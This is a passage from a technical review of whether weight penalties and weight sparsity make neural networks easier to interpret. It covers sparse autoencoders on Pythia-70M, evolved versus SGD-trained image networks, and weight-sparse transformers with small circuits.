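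Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether a weight penalty improves this agreement in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They penalised the sparse autoencoder's weights and kept the original model fixed. Their results therefore concern a better tool for reading a model and are not evidence that weight penalties make the model itself more readable.

The first tests used MNIST images of 784 pixels and autoencoders with 1,568 latents. A latent counted as shared if a run with another seed had a latent with similar weights, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights. The table shows the percentage of live latents that were shared. A latent is live if the cosine similarity between its own encoder and decoder weights is above 0.1.

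| Weight penalty | Encoder and decoder start independently | Decoder starts as a copy of the encoder, with directions of length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 2.9% | 22.5% |

Both penalties helped much more when combined with the matched start and the fixed decoder lengths. With fixed lengths, the L2 penalty on the decoder is constant, so only the encoder's weights can shrink. The improvement also depends on the measure. Over all latents, including dead ones, L2 lowered the average similarity between best matches from 0.48 to 0.39, whereas L1 raised it to 0.55.

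The language-model test used Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, and autoencoders with 16,384 latents that keep only the k most active for each input. An L2 penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35% at all four values of k. But it also eliminated most of the latents. With k = 40, only 1,699 remained, and about 600 of those were shared, compared with at most about 330 of the original 16,384. The number of reproducible features therefore rose far less than the percentage did.

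A likely reason for the losses is that a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The penalty then shrinks its encoder weights, which makes it less likely to reach the top k later.

To measure interpretability, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live latents from each autoencoder. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The average score was about the same with and without the L2 penalty. But the procedure produced a valid description for all 300 latents without the penalty and for only 185 with it.

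They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it writes. A language model judged whether steering had clearly changed the text's relation to the described concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but the second figure excludes the 115 latents that had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, and chance could easily explain the difference from 6.3%. Descriptions predicted steering success slightly better with the penalty, with the correlation rising from 0.06 to 0.14.

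Jedryszek and Crook attribute most of the steering gain to the smaller number of latents. At k = 40, the only setting in which they tested steering, the surviving directions were no closer to perpendicular than those in the unpenalised autoencoder. They suspect that an unpenalised autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. They did not report the effect of L1 on seed agreement, descriptions or steering in the language model. They also warn that losing so many latents makes the method unsuitable for tasks that need complete coverage. Searching for a rare but dangerous feature in safety research is one such task.

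### Image networks with the same output

A network can also be hard to interpret because it represents the same thing several times, as when the SGD skull network draws the two sides of the skull separately. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means separate mechanisms handle what could be a single regularity, and "entangled" means mechanisms for independent properties interfere with each other. They hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults.

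The results for the other two images, a butterfly and an apple, fit the hypothesis. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple without changing the body. The SGD network for the same apple mixes the stem with the body. The disorder also appeared in networks with only ReLU neurons, so the evolved networks' unusual mixture of sines, Gaussians and other functions did not cause it.

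However, these experiments are a poor test of weight penalties and gradient noise. Every training step used all 65,536 pixels of the image, so there was no gradient noise. The initial weights were not close to zero but had a standard size that keeps activations about equally large from layer to layer. Kumar and colleagues describe no weight penalty. They suggest carefully chosen regularisation as a possible remedy but did not test it.

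An L2 penalty may reduce fracture. Suppose a circuit that draws half of a symmetric image has weights whose squares sum to 50. Two separate circuits, one for each half, would bring the sum to 100. A network could instead compute the distance from the centre line as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which adds 4 to the sum, and use one circuit for both halves, for a total of 54. A real network would not divide so neatly, but duplicating a circuit would still increase the penalty.

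The case that weight-norm penalties reduce entanglement is weaker. Kumar and colleagues argue that the most compressed description of a skull doesn't need a separate control for the jaw, because nothing in a single image shows that the jaw can move. A network with the smallest weight norm could lack that control for the same reason.

The evolved networks may owe their structure to the order in which their features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, before anything that looked like a face. Kumar and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to match Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target can lead to disorder even without gradient descent.

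Architecture matters too. SGD failed to learn the skull in all three attempts on the evolved networks' sparse, irregular wiring, so Kumar and colleagues converted each network into an equivalent one with ordinary dense layers before training it from scratch. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions in this kind of network, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. If so, gradient descent does not always produce the disorder, and the skull result may depend partly on the architecture.

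*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether the evolved structure helps a network learn new images without losing old ones. It compares networks that start from the evolved weights with networks that SGD trained from scratch. Four of the image sets favour the evolved networks because they come from varying a single weight in an evolved network, such as the weight that opens the skull's mouth. That network can produce the new images by changing one number. A third group of networks trains with an additional penalty on differences between hidden features, not on the size of the weights.

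Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same faults. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but that does not show that it had a single mechanism, since the SGD skull network also gives the right output everywhere.

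### Limiting the number of weights

A limit on the number of nonzero weights can distinguish between networks that have the same L2 penalty. The table compares two such networks from an earlier section, which both compute the map diag(4, 1) with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

| | One input per neuron | Rotated by 45 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 10 |
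| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 8.5 |
| Number of nonzero weights | 4 | 8 |

A limit of four nonzero weights excludes the rotated network. An L2 penalty can instead favour spreading a variable across neurons. If two neurons carry the same variable and a third takes that variable as input, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have half the squared norm of weights of 1 and 0. A limit on the number of nonzero weights favours 1 and 0, but it ignores scale. The stretched disc network has as few nonzero weights as the identity network, so limiting the count can help to recover the axes but not the geometry.

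In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

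One study measured the interpretability of a sparse language model by the size of its circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. Each circuit was the smallest set of units found that could still do the task to a fixed accuracy with every other unit held at its average activation. Its size was the number of nonzero weights between those units. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on general Python code. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed the circuit.

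The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses only 9.

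A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. Very long lists did cause this error, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than circuit size because the researchers used their account of the circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen.

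*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, a far higher fraction than in dense models. The tests included Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M.

None of this shows what a stronger L2 penalty would have done. Gao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in the sparse models too, and their main comparison is between sparse and dense models rather than between dense models with different amounts of decay. Since a decay of 0.1 is common in language models, ordinary weight decay evidently does not substitute for limiting the number of weights.

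The measures of interpretability also conflict. At a fixed total size, keeping fewer weights made circuits smaller. But a unit is easier to describe if its activity can be replaced with an on or off value, and keeping fewer weights generally made that replacement harder. Longer training lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

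With the total number of weights fixed, a stricter limit on nonzero weights raises the loss and makes the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has a lower loss and smaller circuits, but it takes more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Part of this inefficiency comes from hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for multiplying dense matrices and about 60 trillion in its other units, and scattered zeros make the faster units hard to use. Special hardware would not close the gap completely, because moving individual weights takes extra circuitry.

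### The cost to the predictor

Changing a model's regularisation to make it easier to interpret may make it worse at its task. If neurons that respond to several features use a limited width more efficiently, a developer who discourages them loses performance, and a competitor who does not will have the stronger model. A safety method that has to work in the worst case therefore needs either an argument that the change does not reduce performance or a way to interpret mixed neurons as they are.

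This objection has little force against ordinary weight decay, since moderate decay on the attention layers slightly improved perplexity in Kobayashi and colleagues' language model. The decay also lowered the rank of those layers, but nobody has shown that this makes attention easier to interpret. The objection is much stronger against changes that clearly affect interpretability. In Liu and colleagues' autoencoder, enough weight decay to remove the overlaps between features also removed the rare features, and the sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computation as comparable dense ones.

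A small increase in average loss can also hide serious damage. In the autoencoder, dropping a feature that is active in one example out of 10,000 adds only about 0.00013 to the loss, compared with a total loss of about 1.33 if nothing is stored. Almost no test of average performance would detect the change. But if the feature indicates that someone is asking for help with an attack, losing it could matter a great deal. Perplexity results like Kobayashi and colleagues' therefore cannot rule out the kind of damage that worst-case arguments are about.

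Developers can preserve a predictor's full ability by leaving it unchanged and putting the constraint on a second model, as Jedryszek and Crook did. Gao and colleagues tried a more ambitious version. They trained a sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The sparse model can be used to explain the dense one only as far as the bridges translate accurately, and the evidence that they do is two hand-picked edits to one four-layer model.
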